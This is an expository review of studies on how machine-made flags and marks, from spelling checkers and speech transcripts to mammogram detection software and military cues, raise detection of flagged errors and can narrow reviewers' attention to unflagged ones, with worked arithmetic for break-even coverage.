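# How machine-generated flags change what human reviewers notice and miss

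## What flags are meant to do and how their effect is measured

A *flag* is a machine-made mark, highlight or comment indicating that a particular place in a piece of work may contain an error. Spelling checkers underline words, code-review tools attach comments to lines of a program, and screening software marks spots on an X-ray. A person still makes the final judgement. Researchers study whether flags help reviewers at the marked places, and whether they make reviewers do worse at the unmarked ones.

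In a ten-page report with twenty errors, software might highlight fifteen sentences. Twelve of them each contain a real error, and these twelve are the *flagged errors*. The other eight errors are *unflagged*. The three error-free sentences that were highlighted carry *false flags*. *Coverage* is the share of all real errors that are flagged, here twelve out of twenty, or 60 percent. An editor with an hour to spare goes to the highlights first and catches nearly all twelve. She may then skim the rest and miss errors she would have caught by reading the report from start to finish. This is *narrowing*, a fall in the detection or examination of unflagged material compared with review of the same material without flags.

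Reviewers get machine-generated flags because unaided review is slow and misses many errors. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, report that individuals find 50 to 80 percent of planted errors in test spreadsheets, and that software engineers find 40 to 60 percent in code. The amount of work to check has also grown. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company whose technology chief asked engineers to use AI to finish twice as many code changes. Each reviewer's load doubled, automated tools were soon reviewing more changes than people were, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment.

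### Omission and commission

People make two kinds of mistake with an imperfect aid, usually called omission errors and commission errors, the terms Skitka uses in *Automation*, a report for NASA on computerised monitoring aids. An *omission error* is missing a real problem because the machine did not point to it, as when an editor passes over a wrong date because nothing on that page is highlighted. A *commission error* is accepting a machine's false claim, as when she "corrects" a figure that was right. Both are symptoms of *automation bias*, which means giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, or relying on it instead of checking for oneself. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, reports both errors with imperfect decision aids. It also found a related habit, complacency, in both experts and novices, and simple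 practice did not eliminate it.

Some flags include a *critique*, a written comment that quotes part of a work and explains what is wrong with it. A *hallucinated critique* describes a problem that does not exist, so the reviewer has to refute its argument as well as ignore the flag.

When the flags appear may also matter. In a *review-first display*, the reviewer records a judgement before seeing them. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, compared this procedure with showing the flags from the start, for specialists reading breast X-rays. They thought that looking at the unflagged X-ray first would better protect the reader's own judgement, and that starting with the flags would save work. They also noted that nothing in the usual set-up necessarily makes readers follow the slower, review-first procedure.

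### The arithmetic

Whether flags help overall depends on how much they raise detection of flagged errors, how much they lower detection of unflagged errors, and what share of errors is flagged. Let s be coverage. Let f and u be the detection rates for flagged and unflagged errors when reviewers can see the flags, and let bF and bU be the baseline detection rates for the same two groups when reviewers see no flags.

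With flags, reviewers find a share sf + (1 − s)u of all errors. Without flags they find s·bF + (1 − s)·bU. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives

net change = s(f − bF) − (1 − s)(bU − u)

The quantity bU − u is narrowing, measured in errors missed. If it is zero or negative, flags that help where they point help overall at any coverage. If it is positive, there is some coverage at which gain and loss cancel. Setting the net change to zero gives s(f − bF) = (1 − s)(bU − u), and collecting the terms in s gives

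break-even coverage = (bU − u) / [(f − bF) + (bU − u)]

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose reviewers without flags find half of all errors, whichever group the errors belong to, so bF = bU = 0.5. With flags they find 90 percent of flagged errors and 30 percent of the rest. The gain is 0.4 per flagged error and the loss 0.2 per unflagged error, so break-even coverage is 0.2/0.6, or one third. For a body of work with 100 errors:

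| | Coverage 25% | Coverage 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged errors found | 22.5 of 25 | 54 of 60 |
| Unflagged errors found | 22.5 of 75 | 12 of 40 |
| Total with flags | 45 | 66 |
| Total without flags | 50 | 50 |
| Net change | −5 points | +16 points |

The reviewers behave identically in both columns. Only the machine's coverage differs, and it decides whether the flags do harm or good.

Errors also differ in severity, and accounting for this can reverse the result. Suppose coverage stays at 60 percent, but the machine flags mostly slips of wording and misses mostly errors of substance, each of which does five times as much harm. The weighted gain is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the weighted loss is 0.4 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.40. Reviewers still find 16 points more errors with the flags, but they prevent less harm overall. The flags now cover only 23 percent of the total harm (0.6 out of 2.6), which is below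 the break-even share of one third.

Coverage is also easy to confuse with the quality of human follow-up. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error checking in the American food-assistance programme, treats them separately. It assumes that the machine flags 80 percent of detectable errors, that 80 percent of flags point to real errors, and that staff correct 80 percent of the real errors they are shown. Under these assumptions, flags lead to the correction of 64 percent of detectable errors. Staff who corrected every real error they were shown would reach 80 percent, and could exceed that only by looking beyond the flags.

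The formula is limited because f and u will probably change when coverage changes. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) uses two terms from alarm research that help explain why. Compliance is a person's dependence on the alarm when it sounds, and reliance is dependence on it when it is silent. Frequent false alarms weaken compliance, which in a review task would lower f. An alarm that rarely misses anything strengthens reliance, which could lower u.

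Designers usually cannot raise coverage without adding false flags. In one of the Wickens and Colcombe experiments, the alert went off for 36 of 46 real aircraft conflicts and 10 of 34 harmless passes. In a second experiment with a more sensitive setting, it went off for 42 of the 46 conflicts and 16 of the 34 harmless passes. A break-even figure therefore describes one machine at one setting, and should be measured again for any other.

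### Why a gap between flagged and unflagged errors proves little

If reviewers find a larger share of flagged errors than unflagged ones, that alone doesn't show that the flags narrowed their attention, because the flagged errors may have been easier to find. Suppose reviewers with flags found 90 percent of flagged errors and 30 percent of unflagged ones. If the machine flagged misspelt names but not faulty reasoning, reviewers might have found the same percentages without flags.

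Machines often flag the easier errors. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues report in *Computer Aided Detection* that software for breast X-rays tended to mark the cancers that readers would have caught anyway. Aurigemma and Panko came to a similar view of spreadsheets. Their student inspectors, working without software, found 69 percent of execution errors (the person knew what to enter but entered it wrongly) and only 48 percent of planning errors (the person had the wrong formula in mind). Two commercial checking tools also did better on execution errors, but the evidence on them is thin because they produced only five useful flags in 970 opportunities.

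The opposite pattern can also occur. Aurigemma and Panko reprint results from a 2004 thesis by Warren Anderson, who had 65 people and 11 tools check a spreadsheet with 15 planted errors. People caught a number stored as text 15 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the tools. They caught a sum that included extra cells 57 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the tools. If flags fall mostly on errors that people tend to miss, comparing f with u would understate or hide narrowing.

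Strigini and colleagues show how much of the gap between readers' miss rates for marked and unmarked cancers can come from the mix of cases. Their example uses made-up but realistic figures for X-rays of patients with cancer, 80 percent of them easy to read and 20 percent difficult. In the easy cases, readers miss 14 percent of the cancers the machine marks and 18 percent of those it leaves unmarked. In the difficult cases, they miss 40 percent and 90 percent. Across all cases, they miss about 18 percent of marked cancers and 61 percent of unmarked ones, partly because most of the unmarked cancers are difficult cases, while only about one in seven of the marked ones is. Even the large gap among the difficult cases may not be an effect of the marks, because that group could itself contain easier cases that both machine and reader catch and harder ones that both miss.

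The same example suggests that a machine's skill at flagging errors matters more on difficult cases than on easy ones. Cutting the machine's failures on easy cases to a tenth barely changes the final result, because readers do almost as well on those cases without a flag. The same improvement on difficult cases helps much more, even though there are far fewer of them. In the net-change formula, bF is already high for easy cases, so f − bF has little room to grow.

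A sound test therefore keeps the errors fixed and varies only whether reviewers see the flags. Researchers first run the machine over the material and sort the errors into those it flags and those it does not. Some reviewers then work with the flags and others without them, and both groups are scored on both sets of errors. The difference between the groups on unflagged errors (u against bU) measures narrowing, and the difference on flagged errors (f against bF) measures how much the flags help.

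Skitka's experiment is a clear model of this, although its subject was flight monitoring and not documents. Eighty undergraduates steered a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that called for a button press. Half of them had an aid that announced events, but it stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were. Those with the aid missed on average 2.44 of the six silent events. Those without it missed 0.18 of the same six, so the difficulty of the events cannot explain the difference. (The report's discussion gives the aided group 65 percent correct on these events, slightly better than 2.44 misses implies.)

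Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. It got about eleven more events right where the aid was correct, about two fewer where the aid gave no flag (omission errors), and about four fewer where the aid was wrong (commission errors), which roughly accounts for the difference. The net-change formula leaves out commission errors because it counts only real errors found or missed, so a full account of a flagging system must also include the correct responses lost to false flags.

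Nobody can identify an omission error from a single miss, because the editor who overlooked the wrong date might have overlooked it anyway. Omission errors show up only as a difference between miss rates. An overall average can hide them completely, since at the break-even coverage a real gain and a real loss cancel out. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, give this warning about common ways of assessing computer aids. They reanalysed a trial in which 50 professionals read the same 180 X-ray cases with and without computer support.

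### What studies count

The number of errors found is the most direct evidence, and the only measure that can be used in the formula as is. Counting them requires a list of the true errors, which researchers get by planting errors or by having experts mark up the material. *QE4PE* (2025), a study of people correcting machine translations, planted critical errors and then checked by hand whether editors working with and without highlights had changed them. But coverage measured on planted errors may be much too high. According to Aurigemma and Panko, checking software in earlier studies found 50 to 80 percent of planted spreadsheet errors, while the tools they tried usefully flagged almost none of the errors that students had made by accident.

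Scoring also has to account for where the reviewer saw the problem, because a yes-or-no score counts recalling a patient with cancer as a success even if the reader picked out a spot that was not the cancer. Alberdi and colleagues found that this happened in about 13.5 percent of the decisions to recall a patient who had cancer.

Software logs make it easy to collect the places where reviewers commented or edited, but they don't show whether the reviewers were right, since an edit to a sound sentence counts as much as a correction. Fewer comments on unflagged passages might mean that reviewers missed errors or only that they quibbled less. At the company studied by He and colleagues, reviews without comments became more common, yet the rates at which engineers undid or repaired merged changes stayed flat. That is some reason not to treat a lack of comments as proof that reviewers missed errors,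 though errors in code can go unnoticed for a long time. Researchers also have to separate human comments from automated ones, which made up about half of the total at that company.

Gaze recordings show whether a reviewer looked at a passage and for how long. Unlike a count of errors found, they can distinguish errors that nobody looked at from errors that someone looked at but failed to recognise. If reviewers look less at unflagged text, that is direct evidence that their examination has narrowed. It is weaker evidence that they miss more errors, because they may catch an obvious mistake at a glance and still miss a subtle one after a long look.

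Recording the time reviewers spend on each passage shows how much effort a review takes and how they divide it. Reviewers who spend less time on unflagged text may be neglecting it, or they may be saving time sensibly if that text is mostly sound. Only the errors found there can show which. Large time savings are still suspect. Aurigemma and Panko note that people can inspect only about 100 to 200 lines of code an hour, and that the share of errors they detect falls rapidly above this pace.

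## Cued targets and marked mammograms

Psychologists first measured narrowing in people searching pictures, where the computer helps only by marking a location. One line of research began with military displays that draw a cue over the landscape, and the other with software that draws boxes on mammograms (breast X-rays). These cues and boxes are flags without comments, and a target without one corresponds to an unflagged error.

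### Cues in the landscape

In two experiments published in 1999, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull had people search for military targets in a virtual landscape. Cues appeared either on a see-through head-mounted display or on one that the searcher had to look down at. The cues helped people find expected targets but drew attention away from unexpected ones. The head-mounted cues were more useful, but they lay directly over the scene and made small uncued targets harder to spot.

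In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (2000), Yeh and Wickens then varied how reliable the cues were. Sixteen military personnel looked for camouflaged targets while doing a second task that involved the terrain. Only some targets had cues, and the cues were either 100 or 75 percent reliable. The cues again helped people find expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones, an effect known as attentional tunnelling. But when an unexpected target appeared together with a cued object, people detected it more often if the cues were only 75 percent reliable. *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001) describes a similar search by sixteen participants piloting an unmanned aircraft, with the same two levels of reliability.

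A cue looks the same on the screen however accurate it has been, so tunnelling can't happen only because the symbol catches the eye. It must also depend on how much people rely on the cue.

These tasks only partly resemble document review. The unexpected target has no cue, but the searcher also isn't looking for it. An editor who knows that the software misses errors does expect to find some outside the highlights.

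Later results suggest that expectation matters. In Nicoll's *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (2024), players of a military video game clicked on any threat they saw. Cues pointed to the frequent threats and never to a rare one. In the first experiment, the rare threat appeared repeatedly, and players tended to detect it less often with cues, but not significantly so. In the second, it appeared once, and players with cues missed it more often than players without. Players who have already seen the rare threat have a reason to keep looking for it, which may explain the difference, although Nicoll also switched from comparing the same players with and without cues to comparing separate groups.

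The second experiment included uninformative cues, which also increased misses, so some of the harm probably came from clutter on the screen. When Nicoll repeated the experiment in virtual reality, the informative cues had much the same effect as before, but the uninformative ones made little difference.

Cues do not always clearly increase misses, even when the uncued target is rare. *Enhancing visual search performance*, a dissertation on head-mounted displays, reports three experiments in which people searched for a routine target and a less expected, higher-priority one that was never cued. Cues sped up the search in all three. There was only a trend towards missing the high-priority target, but people clearly tended to follow wrong cues.

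### Correct, misplaced and missing marks

Mammograms allow a cleaner test, because researchers can paste a cancer into a healthy image and choose whether to mark it. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) did this in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, which reports five experiments, each with 24 volunteers trained to recognise the masses. Red boxes simulated the output of detection software. Of the images with a cancer, 60% had a box around the cancer, 20% had a box around another part of the breast, and 20% had no box. About a quarter of the cancer-free images also had a box. The volunteers knew that the boxes would usually be right but not always.

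Coverage was therefore 60 percent. The researchers chose which cancers to mark, so the unmarked ones should have been no harder to find. With real software they may be harder, which is the main difficulty in comparing misses among flagged and unflagged cancers. Other volunteers searched the same kind of images without a marking system and served as the baseline. The table gives the percentage of cancers missed.

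| Search task | No marking system | Correct mark | Misplaced mark | Mark missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type of cancer, frequent | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| One type of cancer, rare | 10.2 | 5.6 | 14.8 | 25.8 |
| Varied masses, frequent | 8.5 | 2.1 | 24.8 | 13.5 |
| Varied masses, rare | 20.0 | 3.0 | 24.4 | 16.3 |
| Varied masses, frequent, tested alone | 8.5 | 2.6 | 17.7 | 14.6 |

"Frequent" means that half the images contained a target, and "rare" means that 2 percent contained a cancer. In the tasks with varied masses, people looked for any of four cancerous and four benign masses, but the figures cover only the cancerous ones. The last row comes from volunteers who did only the frequent condition, compared with the same baseline as the third row.

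Rarity alone makes people miss more targets, as the column without a marking system shows. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 percent of targets when they appeared half the time, 16 percent when they appeared 10 percent of the time, and 30 percent when they appeared 1 percent of the time. Searchers who seldom find anything give up sooner and want more evidence before they report a target. Cancers appear in fewer than 1 percent of screening mammograms. When another team added known cancers to a clinic's ordinary workload, trained readers missed 30 percent of them. Kunar and colleagues also cite clinical studies in which rarity made little difference, so the size of the effect in practice remains disputed.

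Narrowing was clear when there was one type of cancer and targets were rare. Volunteers without a marking system missed 10.2 percent of cancers. Volunteers with one missed 25.8 percent of those that had no mark, a difference Kunar and colleagues found statistically reliable. Averaged over misplaced and missing marks, they missed 20.3 percent of unmarked cancers, 10.1 points more than volunteers without the system. Marks reduced misses on marked cancers by only 4.6 points, since people found most of those cancers without help. With these figures, the net-change formula gives a break-even coverage of 69 percent. At the actual coverage of 60 percent, volunteers with marks missed about 11.5 percent of all cancers, slightly more than those without. Kunar and colleagues cite studies that put the coverage of commercial software between 57 and 85 percent, a range that includes the break-even point.

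The volunteers with marks searched 5,000 images in the rare condition, over five sessions, while the baseline group searched 1,000. Tiredness or habit might therefore account for part of the difference between the groups.

The marks appear much more helpful when masses vary and targets are rare. Correct marks cut misses from 20.0 to 3.0 percent. Misplaced marks raised them to 24.4 percent, but volunteers missed cancers with no mark slightly less often than in the baseline. Overall, volunteers with the marking system missed about half as many cancers as those without it, but they also raised more false alarms. Among images with no mass, volunteers without the system reported one in 13.1 percent, while those with it did so in 32.2 percent of unmarked images and 47.0 percent of marked ones. People who report masses more often will miss fewer cancers, regardless of how well they search.

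Kunar and colleagues conclude that misplaced and missing marks both lead to more misses than having no system. In every row of the table, misplaced marks led to more misses. Missing marks did too, except in the task with varied and rare masses.

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe had reported a similar loss in 2012, in an eye-tracking study where people did a much simpler task, searching for a letter T among Ls. They compared displays that appeared with marks already on them with displays that had none. The marks drew attention away from unmarked areas, and people did poorly on targets there. According to Kunar, a wrong mark hurt performance more when targets were rare, and less when people had to click on a spot to ask for the computer's opinion.

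### Where radiologists look

Radiologists in an eye-tracking study examined more of a chest X-ray when suspected lesions were marked, the opposite of what we would expect if marks pulled attention away from the rest of the image. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 images twice, first with boxes around suspected lesions and again at least two weeks later without them. Lesions were present in 120 images, and 96 of these had a correct box. With the boxes, the radiologists first looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner. They then spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image, and their gaze passed over 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs.

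These gaze results come only from images with a correct box, so they show how thoroughly people look around after the computer has marked a real lesion, but not what they do when it has missed one. People also always saw the images with boxes first, so they may have searched longer partly because the images were unfamiliar.

One of the three radiologists missed many more unmarked lesions when using the marking system. On the 12 images that had a lesion but no boxes, this radiologist found 66.7 percent of the lesions without the system and 16.7 percent with it. The other two improved, from 58.3 to 66.7 percent and from 41.7 to 58.3 percent. With 12 images, each lesion changes a score by about 8 points, so the two improvements mean little, but a fall from eight lesions to two is harder to attribute to chance.

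The same radiologist's detection of correctly marked lesions rose from 82.3 to 99.0 percent, but a large drop in detection of the remaining lesions nearly cancelled that gain, and the overall rate rose only from 79.2 to 80.8 percent. Like the others, this radiologist had looked over more of the lungs when a correct box was present, so a wider search on marked images does not protect against missing unmarked lesions on other images.

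Results from other kinds of scan differ. Matsumoto and colleagues describe a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues in which readers with computer support looked longer at the lesions and examined less of the breast, yet became more accurate. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports an eye-tracking study of colon scans in which marks drew readers to polyps faster but also made them spend longer on the scan. In the chest and colon studies, marks drew readers' eyes to the marked places sooner, but whether people then search the rest more or less seems to depend on the task.

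### Why people miss unmarked targets

A mark might draw a person's gaze and keep it away from the target. People might stop searching sooner because they expect the computer to find whatever is there. Or they might see an unmarked target but demand more evidence before reporting it. All three would increase misses, so an error count alone can't distinguish them.

The best evidence on how cues affect gaze comes from *Errors in Visual Search*, by Li, Wolfe and Hulleman. They distinguish search errors, where the person never looks at the target, from recognition errors, where the person looks at it briefly and moves on. Twenty students searched for a T among 24 letters on a noisy background. They saw each display twice, once with a yellow box around every letter. With the boxes, they missed fewer of the faintest targets, and their eyes landed closer to the letters and rested there for less time.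 Most of the remaining misses of faint targets seemed to be recognition errors. Hulleman, Li and Wolfe (2025) reach the conclusion in their title, *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing*.

Because every letter had a box, these experiments don't test unmarked targets. But if a mark helps by changing where people look, a misplaced mark should draw their eyes away from the target and do more harm than no mark. Kunar and colleagues found this with varied masses, but they found the reverse with a single type of cancer. There, people missed 25.8 percent of rare cancers when there was no mark and 14.8 percent when the mark was misplaced. No mark could have drawn people's eyes away in the unmarked images, so something else must also cause misses.

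A mark can also get in the way physically. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) point out that a mark drawn on a mammogram covers some of the tissue. Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003) examined the clutter that such overlays add to a scene in their paper *Head Up versus Head Down*.

**Early stopping.** If reviewers miss cancers because they stop searching early, a missing mark should do at least as much harm as a misplaced one, since an unmarked image looks as if the computer has cleared it. Response times give this some support. In the task with one type of rare cancer, volunteers with a marking system took 0.67 seconds to dismiss an unmarked, cancer-free image, compared with 0.93 seconds for volunteers without it. However, the group with marks had far more practice. Volunteers who did only the task with varied and frequent masses, and so completed only 400 trials, took 2.3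 seconds with marks, compared with 2.1 in the baseline. They still missed more of the unmarked cancers, even though they weren't hurrying.

Eye tracking by Du-Crow and colleagues, which Kunar describes, provides better evidence. Their readers searched an image unaided before seeing the marks, and even then they examined less of it than people who would get no marks. Since no marks were on the screen yet, expecting help was apparently enough to reduce their search. This suggests that asking readers to look unaided first doesn't guarantee a full search.

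**A stricter standard of evidence.** Signal detection theory, a common method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, describes performance with two numbers. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and read "d prime", is how well a person's answers separate images with a target from images without one. The *criterion*, written c, is how much evidence the person wants before answering yes. A person with a high c misses more targets and gives fewer false alarms. A person with a low d′ does badly on at least one of the two and often on both. If H is the share of targets reported and F the share of target-free images in which the person wrongly reports one, then

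d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, counted in standard deviations. The z of 50 percent is 0, and the z of 84 percent is about 1.

In an experiment with a target prevalence of 10 percent, Kunar found that sensitivity (d′) was highest with correct marks, lower with missing marks and lowest with misplaced ones. The criterion for reporting a target was strictest when the mark was missing. So people seem more reluctant to report a cancer the computer hasn't marked, and worse at judging whether there is one when the mark is somewhere else. The experiment had no condition without a marking system, so it can't show whether having one made people stricter.

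The averages in the 2017 experiments with varied masses allow a rough comparison. Researchers normally calculate d′ and c for each person, and calculating them from group averages gives only approximate values.

| Condition | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent targets, no marking system | 2.6 | −0.1 |
| Frequent targets tested alone, mark missing | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Frequent targets tested alone, mark misplaced | 2.1 | 0.1 |
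| Rare targets, no marking system | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Rare targets, mark missing | 1.4 | −0.3 |
| Rare targets, mark misplaced | 0.8 | −0.3 |

For frequent targets, a missing mark left sensitivity almost unchanged and made people stricter, as this explanation predicts. For rare targets, a missing mark reduced sensitivity and made people readier to say yes, so strictness can't explain their misses. Their miss rate for unmarked cancers was low, which looked like an absence of narrowing, but they were also worse at telling images with a mass from those without. In both halves of the table, a misplaced mark reduced sensitivity most.

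Even a clear rise in c does not prove that people judged more strictly. A searcher might find 90 percent of targets and give false alarms on 2 percent of the other images. If she starts dismissing one image in six without looking, those rates fall to 75 percent and about 1.7 percent. Her d′ falls from 3.3 to 2.8 and her c rises from 0.4 to 0.7, although she judges the images she does look at exactly as before. Early stopping can therefore look like stricter judgement, and only gaze or time records can distinguish the two. In the task with frequent, varied masses tested alone, the response times suggest that people judged more strictly.

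Another of Kunar and colleagues' results is hard to explain by where people looked or when they stopped searching, because it concerns cancers they had already found. When volunteers reported a mass, they also classified it as cancerous or benign. In the experiment with both rare and frequent masses, they correctly classified 73.7 percent of the cancers they found when the image had no mark, but only 60.1 percent when there was a mark elsewhere in the image. The researchers suggest that people took a mass outside the mark to be benign because the computer had not flagged it.

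Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, also tested warnings. Telling people about the software's drawbacks made no difference at first, but a stronger warning with stronger instructions reduced their over-reliance. A warning should not easily reduce a purely automatic pull on the eye. Together with the finding that less reliable cues cause less tunnelling, this indicates that beliefs about the machine are a large part of the cause. Gaze capture probably adds to the harm when the mark is in the wrong place.

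### From images to text

Some of this should apply to documents. Errors in a carefully prepared text are rare, and reviewers who seldom find any may stop early or become reluctant to object, with or without flags. They can also assume that a page without flags has passed the machine's check.

The effects are unlikely to be as large when people review text. Kunar and colleagues placed each cancer so that it was clearly distinguishable once someone looked at it, and their volunteers usually decided within a second or two. Li and colleagues include an editor's search for typing errors among their examples of visual search, and a misspelt word is easy to recognise on sight. But a reviewer can read a sentence containing a wrong date or a faulty inference with full attention and still miss the error, because finding it requires understanding the argument or checking a source. For such errors, a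 highlight that only directs attention would help less than a box around a tumour does.

Order also matters. A person searching an image can look anywhere in it, and may never look at whole regions if they stop early. Someone who reads a text from beginning to end will reach every unflagged sentence, even if they give some of them little thought. Flags could lead reviewers to jump between marked passages instead of reading straight through. Skipping the text in between might do more harm than skipping part of an image, because a sentence can be wrong only in light of another several pages earlier, and a reviewer who jumps between flags may never read both.

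Finally, the volunteers gave a single yes-or-no answer per image, and each image held at most one target. A report may contain twenty errors, so a reviewer has to keep looking after finding one. Experiments with one target per image can't show whether correcting a flagged error makes her more alert to similar errors or convinces her that she has finished the page.

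## Proofreading and fact-checking text with highlighted words

### Spelling and grammar checkers

In an experiment published in 2005, Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, and his colleagues had 65 university students edit a business letter in Microsoft Word. The spelling and grammar checker was on for 37 students and off for the 28 in the control group. Unlike the mammograms, the letter contained many errors.

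The letter contained five errors that the checker underlined, five that it missed, and five correct passages that it underlined by mistake. The checker therefore caught half of the errors, and half of its flags were false. It missed "role-out" for "roll-out", for example, because "role" is a real word. The researchers also split the students into groups with higher and lower verbal ability, at the median of their university admission test scores.

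The checker helped students find the errors it flagged, as its makers intended. When it was off, students with lower verbal scores missed far more of these errors than students with higher scores, but they caught up when it was on. Students with higher scores gained much less because they found most of these errors without it.

Students' attention clearly narrowed when the checker was on, and they missed more of the errors it hadn't flagged. Students with higher scores did much better than the rest without the checker, but with it they left nearly twice as many of these errors in the letter and did no better than students with lower scores. Students with lower scores, who already missed more of these errors without the checker, did somewhat worse with it.

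The letter had as many flagged errors as unflagged ones, so the flags helped overall only if the gain per flagged error was larger than the loss per unflagged one. For the stronger writers, the loss was probably larger.

False flags misled students of both higher and lower ability. The two groups did about equally well on the five correct passages with the checker off, but with it on, both introduced errors into many of them by following the software's advice. Accepting one false suggestion can also trigger another. Given the correct sentence "Multiple regression was run", Word suggested "regressions", and then underlined "was" because it no longer agreed. A writer who accepts both changes ends up with "Multiple regressions were run", which is grammatical but means something else.

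The San Mateo Daily Journal gives total errors for 33 undergraduates in Galletta's research. Students with higher verbal scores averaged 5 errors without the software and 16 with it, while those with lower scores averaged 12.3 without it and 17 with it. The totals of 16 and 17 exceed the 15 test items in the letter, so they must include something else, perhaps mistakes that students introduced. The error totals agree with the main result but can't be used as detection rates.

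Galletta and his colleagues attribute the loss to misplaced trust and a wish to avoid effort. Error counts can't show whether students skipped the unmarked sentences or read them and assumed they were fine. The effect sizes are also uncertain because the four groups had only about 16 students each.

### Speech transcripts

Judging a grammar flag requires knowing grammar, but people checking a transcript of their own dictation already know what it should contain. In *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*, Vertanen and Kristensson (2008) had 16 volunteers read short passages aloud to speech-recognition software. The software's transcript then replaced each passage. The volunteers clicked on every error they could find, and the program corrected it at once, so the recorded time covered finding errors but not retyping words.

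Vertanen and Kristensson had each volunteer check 20 plain transcripts and 20 with red underlining, and varied which kind came first. The lower the software's confidence (its estimate of the probability that a word was right), the stronger the red. Above 0.9 the line was almost invisible, so they treated errors above that level as unmarked. They sorted the errors in the plain transcripts in the same way, which gives a baseline for both marked and unmarked errors.

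| Share of errors found | Plain transcript | With underlining |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with confidence of 0.9 or less (underlined) | 81% | 92% |
| Errors with confidence above 0.9 (not underlined) | 82% | 71% |
| All errors | 81% | 84% |

The two baseline rates are almost equal, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the 21-point gap between marked and unmarked errors in the last column.

The gain on marked errors is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the loss on unmarked errors is not (p = 0.085). If underlining had no effect on unmarked errors, a difference this large would still appear in about 8 or 9 of every 100 such experiments, and researchers usually require fewer than 5. Vertanen and Kristensson's abstract reports that people found unmarked errors less often, without this qualification. The loss also amounts to only one or two more missed errors per person. The software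 got 8.5 percent of words wrong, which is about 34 errors in each volunteer's 20 underlined transcripts of roughly 20 words. About 13 of these were unmarked, and the share that people found fell by 11 points.

About 62 percent of the errors must have been underlined for the rates of 92 percent on underlined errors and 71 percent on the rest to average out at 84 percent. The gain on underlined errors and the loss on the rest are both 11 points, so underlining helps overall only if it covers more than half of the errors. It should therefore have helped slightly here, and it did, by 3 points, though a difference that small could easily be chance.

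Volunteers took 9.7 seconds per transcript with underlining and 9.0 without it, a difference that could also be due to chance. Vertanen and Kristensson think it plausible that people trusted the underlining and stopped checking the other words, but a single time for the whole transcript can't confirm that. If volunteers did neglect those words, they spent the time they saved on the underlined ones.

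False flags did little harm in Vertanen and Kristensson's study. The software underlined 7.7 percent of correct words, or close to 30 per volunteer, but volunteers clicked on an average of 4.1 correct words with underlining and 5.4 without it. Galletta's students were much easier to mislead, probably because the volunteers remembered what they had just said and the underlining didn't offer them a replacement to accept.

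In newer speech recognisers, low confidence is still an imperfect sign of a mistake. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025), which includes a user study with 36 people, found that confidence scores correlate with accuracy, but that error detectors based on them often miss errors or mark many correct words.

### Highlights in the wrong place

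In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) varied the quality of highlights to find out how much it matters. The highlights marked passages that were supposed to help with a decision, not possible errors. In the main experiment, 1,337 online workers answered one of three questions about a series of texts: whether a research abstract described a study of older adults, whether it described a study of technology for online social interaction, or whether a customer review was about a book. Different groups saw useful highlights in all the texts, in 66 percent, in 33 percent or in none, with useless or misleading highlights in the rest. A control group saw no highlights. The instructions said only that the highlights might help.

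Even consistently useful highlights didn't reliably make workers more accurate than they were without highlights. Median accuracy rose from 67 to 78 percent on the question about older adults, but the differences between groups on that question were not statistically significant. Median accuracy stayed at 67 percent on the question about social technology and at 94 percent on the reviews.

Most of the evidence that bad highlights do harm comes from the reviews. Workers who got useful highlights in only a third of the texts were significantly less accurate than every other group, including the one with no highlights. On the question about social technology, the only significant difference was between workers whose highlights were always useful and those whose highlights were never useful. Ramírez and colleagues conclude that bad highlighting can hurt accuracy and say this held across all three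 sets of texts, but their tests don't support a claim that broad.

On the reviews, highlights that were useful a third of the time did more damage than highlights that were never useful. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that workers who saw only useless highlights learned to ignore them and look elsewhere. Highlights that are sometimes right are harder to dismiss, and the same may be true of flags from a mediocre checker, which a reviewer has to judge one by one.

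In a second experiment with long abstracts, 83 percent of the highlights were useful, and they helped workers decide 34 to 44 percent faster. Median accuracy was 67 percent with or without them. A third experiment, with 1,035 workers, used highlights chosen by three computer programs. Only 18 to 62 percent of these were useful, depending on the program and the question, and they didn't improve accuracy. One program, designed to find answers to questions, picked out a passage even when the text contained no relevant evidence. An error checker that must always mark something would similarly flag correct text.

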